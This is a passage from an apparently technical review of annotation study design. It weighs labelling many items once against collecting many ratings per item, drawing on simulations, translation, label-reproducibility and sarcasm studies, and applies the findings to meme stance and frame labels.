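Another of their simulations, based on the toxic comments, shows how often the better system came out ahead with 2,500 ratings:

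| Items × ratings per item | By accuracy | By total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 × 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 500 × 5 | 70% | 78% |
| 100 × 25 | 56% | 77% |
| 10 × 250 | 23% | 87% |

With one rating per item, the two scores are equivalent, because an answer either matches the rating or doesn't. For total variation, five ratings per item did worse than either extreme, and 250 did barely better than one. Accuracy got steadily worse as the number of items fell. One reason is that each system's answer is its most frequent response. This removes the worse system's random errors, so it catches up with the better one, though a system that gave the same wrong answer every time would not.

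### Rating translations once

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) studied how to rank translation systems reliably. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations of 181 English documents into German and Chinese, and three of them checked each translation. A system's score was the average number of penalty points for its errors.

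The researchers drew subsets of these ratings to imitate smaller studies. When one study found a significant difference between systems, they checked how often a second study ranked those systems in the same order. Rankings were consistently more stable when a given number of documents were each rated once than when half as many were each rated twice.

Disagreement on single documents mattered little because it averaged out. When two translators each ranked the Chinese systems from one document, the average rank correlation was only 0.29. The correlation was 0.85 when they used all the documents they had both rated.

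Riley and colleagues caution that the best choice depends on whether documents or raters add more noise, and that their advice may not suit untrained raters. Because their data had three ratings per translation, they could compare one rating with two but not with ten or a hundred.

### Why more items win for a simple average

The translation score is a simple average of ratings. If $N$ items have $K$ ratings each, the variance of such an average is

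$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between items and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between ratings of the same item. The budget fixes $NK$, so the second term is the same however the ratings are divided among items. The first term is smallest when $N$ is as large as possible, which means one rating per item.

Suppose a system's answers match 90% of people on half the items and 50% on the other half. Its average agreement with a random annotator is 70%, with a variance of $\sigma_b^2 = 0.04$ between items and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.17$ within items. With 1,000 labels, the standard error of the estimated average is 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 items labelled once, 1.9 for 200 items labelled five times, and 6.5 for ten items labelled a hundred times.

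The same reasoning applies to repeated answers from a model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analysed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Adding questions was therefore the best first step, followed by varying the wording of the prompt once no more questions were available.

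Training data differ from benchmark data because a model can average out some of the noise as it learns. Khetan (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, showed that if annotators are accurate enough, it is better to label many training examples once than to label fewer examples repeatedly. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, found that relabelling the same examples becomes more important as the labels get noisier.

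### Noise in the target

The simple formula does not apply when a system is scored against each item's average rating or distribution of labels. With few ratings per item, this target is inaccurate, so even a perfect system appears to make errors.

Suppose people's ratings of an item have a standard deviation of one point. One system always reports the true average, while another is always 0.3 points too high. The last column shows how many standard errors separate the two systems' scores with 1,000 ratings in total.

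| Ratings per item | Perfect system's mean absolute error | Worse system's error | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 4.2 |
| 25 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 6.0 |

The true gap in error between the perfect system and the other is 0.3 points. With five ratings per item, the benchmark would show a gap of 0.08, because the noise raises the perfect system's error more than the other's. Adding items would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 0.3.

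More ratings also make the gap easier to detect, but only moderately. The improvement from 3.9 to 6.0 standard errors depends on the worse system being wrong by the same amount on every item. If its errors varied a lot between items, the ten items in the last row would give an unreliable result.

The simulations by Homan and colleagues show a larger benefit partly because the simulated systems' responses vary as much as people's. If both systems in the table answered with a standard deviation of one point and gave as many responses as there were ratings, the gap would rise from 0.7 to 3.7 standard errors. Much of the benefit of 100 ratings may therefore come from averaging out the systems' own randomness. Researchers can do that without more annotators by running each system 100 times.

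The score does not always determine the best division between items and ratings per item. At shifts of up to 0.1, a score that counts the items on which each system is closer to the human average also worked best with 100 ratings per item in six of the seven datasets. Homan and colleagues had expected this score to work better with more items, since small amounts of noise rarely change which system is closer.

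Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, measured whether annotators fall into opposing camps on toxicity and hate speech data. They found that 20 annotators per comment were enough, with only small gains beyond that. They could not tell whether this number applies to other kinds of data, because they knew of no other datasets with so many annotators per item.

### Annotators who label many items

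These simulations treat every rating as if it came from a different person. In most datasets, most annotators label more than one item, and someone who is strict on one item may be strict on the others too. In the extreme case where the same $K$ people label all $N$ items, the variance of a simple average has another term:

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK}$$

The new variance, $\sigma_r^2$, describes how much annotators differ in their overall tendencies. More items don't reduce this term, but more annotators do.

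In the earlier example with 1,000 labels, suppose the system's agreement with individual annotators also varies from person to person, with a standard deviation of five points. A single annotator who labels all 1,000 items then gives a standard error of 5.2 points instead of 1.4. Five annotators who label the same 200 items reduce it to 2.9, and the standard error is lowest with about eight annotators. The advice to label more items once each therefore assumes that the labels come from many people. ClimateMemes has one label per meme, all from the same person, so adding memes would not average out that person's habits.

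When two systems are scored against the same labels, an annotator's general strictness may affect both equally and cancel out, unless one system has learned the annotator's habits. Riley and colleagues used this effect by having the same translator rate every system's version of a document. This roughly doubled the stability of the German rankings compared with assigning translations at random.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, added this effect to the simulations. They resampled real ratings and tracked who gave them. In DICES, all 123 annotators rated all 350 conversations. In the toxicity data, each group of annotators rated a batch of 20 comments.

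For mean absolute error, tracking annotators raised the best number of ratings per item from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. The smallest sufficient budget stayed at 1,000 ratings on DICES but rose from 500 to 1,000 on the toxicity data. The exact numbers are uncertain because the simulations covered only some values between 10 and 100. The best number for DICES could be higher than 100, since that was the maximum tested.

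The results for accuracy were less consistent. One rating per item remained best on the toxicity data, though the necessary budget rose from 500 to 2,500. On DICES, the best number was 40, whereas *Forest vs Tree* had found that one was best. Tracking annotators can't explain this change, because the new simulations also gave 40 without it. The change more likely came from resampling real ratings instead of using fitted distributions, which would mean that even the advice for majority votes depends on how researchers build the simulator.

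### Do the same gold labels come out twice?

Researchers can also test gold labels directly by repeating the annotation with new people. Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker (2022), in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?*, did this for nine test sets. An earlier project had used software to find probably mislabelled items in well-known benchmarks, then asked five crowdworkers to check each one. Wong and colleagues had five new crowdworkers check each item again and compared the two majority votes on whether the benchmark's label was right.

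They also tried more experienced crowdworkers on about 100 items from each set. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

| Test set | Individuals, original round | Majority votes of five, two rounds | Majority votes, experienced crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.144 | 0.071 | 0.379 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.033 | 0.074 | 0.644 |
| 20news, newsgroup posts | −0.005 | 0.075 | 0.306 |
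| CIFAR-10, small images | 0.178 | 0.384 | 0.457 |
| QuickDraw, sketches | 0.245 | 0.387 | 0.668 |
| CIFAR-100, small images | 0.290 | 0.428 | 0.777 |
| ImageNet, photographs | 0.474 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.377 | 0.526 | 0.578 |
| Caltech-256, photographs | 0.423 | 0.582 | 0.756 |

Annotators hardly agreed with each other on the three text sets, so even with five votes per item, the second majority vote was barely related to the first. For IMDB, the two majority votes matched on 59.0% of the reviews, compared with 55.9% expected by chance.

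Using better annotators can improve reliability more than adding many annotators. On the Amazon reviews, alpha between individuals rose from 0.033 to 0.305 with experienced crowdworkers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 for the average label would take about 117 of the original crowdworkers but about nine experienced ones. The estimate of 117 is very rough because 0.033 is not significantly different from zero.

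These values are weak evidence about the full benchmarks because the items were chosen for being difficult. The repetition was also inexact, because Wong and colleagues could not reproduce the example pictures that some of the original crowdworkers had seen. The new crowdworkers agreed with each other less than the original ones did on all nine sets. Agreement dropped most on ImageNet, from 0.474 to 0.224, which may explain why its majority votes were no more consistent than individuals in the original round.

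### Sarcasm with 25 annotators

Swanson, Lukin and colleagues (2017), in *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues*, had 25 crowdworkers judge whether each of 600 replies in online debates was sarcastic. Based on earlier labels from five to seven people per reply, 100 were clearly sarcastic, 100 were clearly not, and 400 were uncertain. Alpha for the new labels was 0.387.

For the uncertain replies, three randomly chosen annotators produced the same label as the full group of 25 about 80% of the time, and ten did so almost 90% of the time. These figures slightly overstate reproducibility because the 25 include the smaller group. Weighting annotators by their estimated reliability was not clearly better than a simple majority vote.

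The researchers also counted how many of the 600 labels changed as they added annotators. Increasing the number of annotators from three to 23 changed 37 labels. Starting from five annotators instead, 20 labels changed, compared with 17 from seven and ten from fifteen. The figure of 37 is hard to reconcile with the 80%, which implies about 80 changes among the uncertain replies alone.

Swanson and colleagues recommend starting with three annotators and adding up to four more if the label is still unclear. This saves money, but it misses ambiguous items when the first three annotators happen to agree. One reply in their data reads only "And this is a bad thing?" None of the original six annotators called it sarcastic, but about half did when 25 people labeled it. If 52% of people see sarcasm in a reply, three annotators will still be unanimous about a quarter of the time, and no more labels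 will be collected.

Other changes suggest that the second group was better at the task. Only two of the five original annotators recognised the sarcasm in a reply about gun bans, while everyone in the second group appears to have recognised it. The second group had to be highly qualified and live in the US, so its larger size does not explain every change.

### Applying the results to stance and frames in images

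None of the simulations used images, but they relied only on the spread of the ratings and not on the content of the items, so the method can work for memes and photographs if researchers know how much annotators differ on them. The specific numbers for toxicity are less useful, since many of them come from ratings on a scale, which can be meaningfully averaged, unlike labels such as "for", "against" and "neither".

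The sarcasm experiment is closer to frame annotation because its alpha of 0.387 is almost the same as the 0.393 for the news photographs, and both tasks use yes-or-no decisions. By the Spearman-Brown formula, about six annotators per photograph would raise the reliability of the combined labels to 0.8. For stance labels with an agreement of 0.7, two would be enough. Both estimates assume that annotators make independent errors, and they apply to averages, so they are only a rough guide to majority votes.

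Rare labels are a strong reason to include many items. "Neither" makes up 4.8% of the stance labels in ClimateMemes, so a random set of ten memes has a 61% chance of containing none, however many people label it. Frames require even more items, because each frame needs enough positive examples of its own.

The number of annotators can also depend on the supply of items. Once researchers have labelled every suitable meme they collected, as in ClimateMemes, they can only spend the rest of the budget on more annotators.

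A pilot could replace most of these guesses. If ten people each labelled the same 50 memes at two minutes per meme, the work would take about 17 hours in total and show how much the labels vary between memes, between annotators and within each meme. Researchers could then enter these values into the public simulator from Korn and Welty's team before deciding how to spend the main budget.
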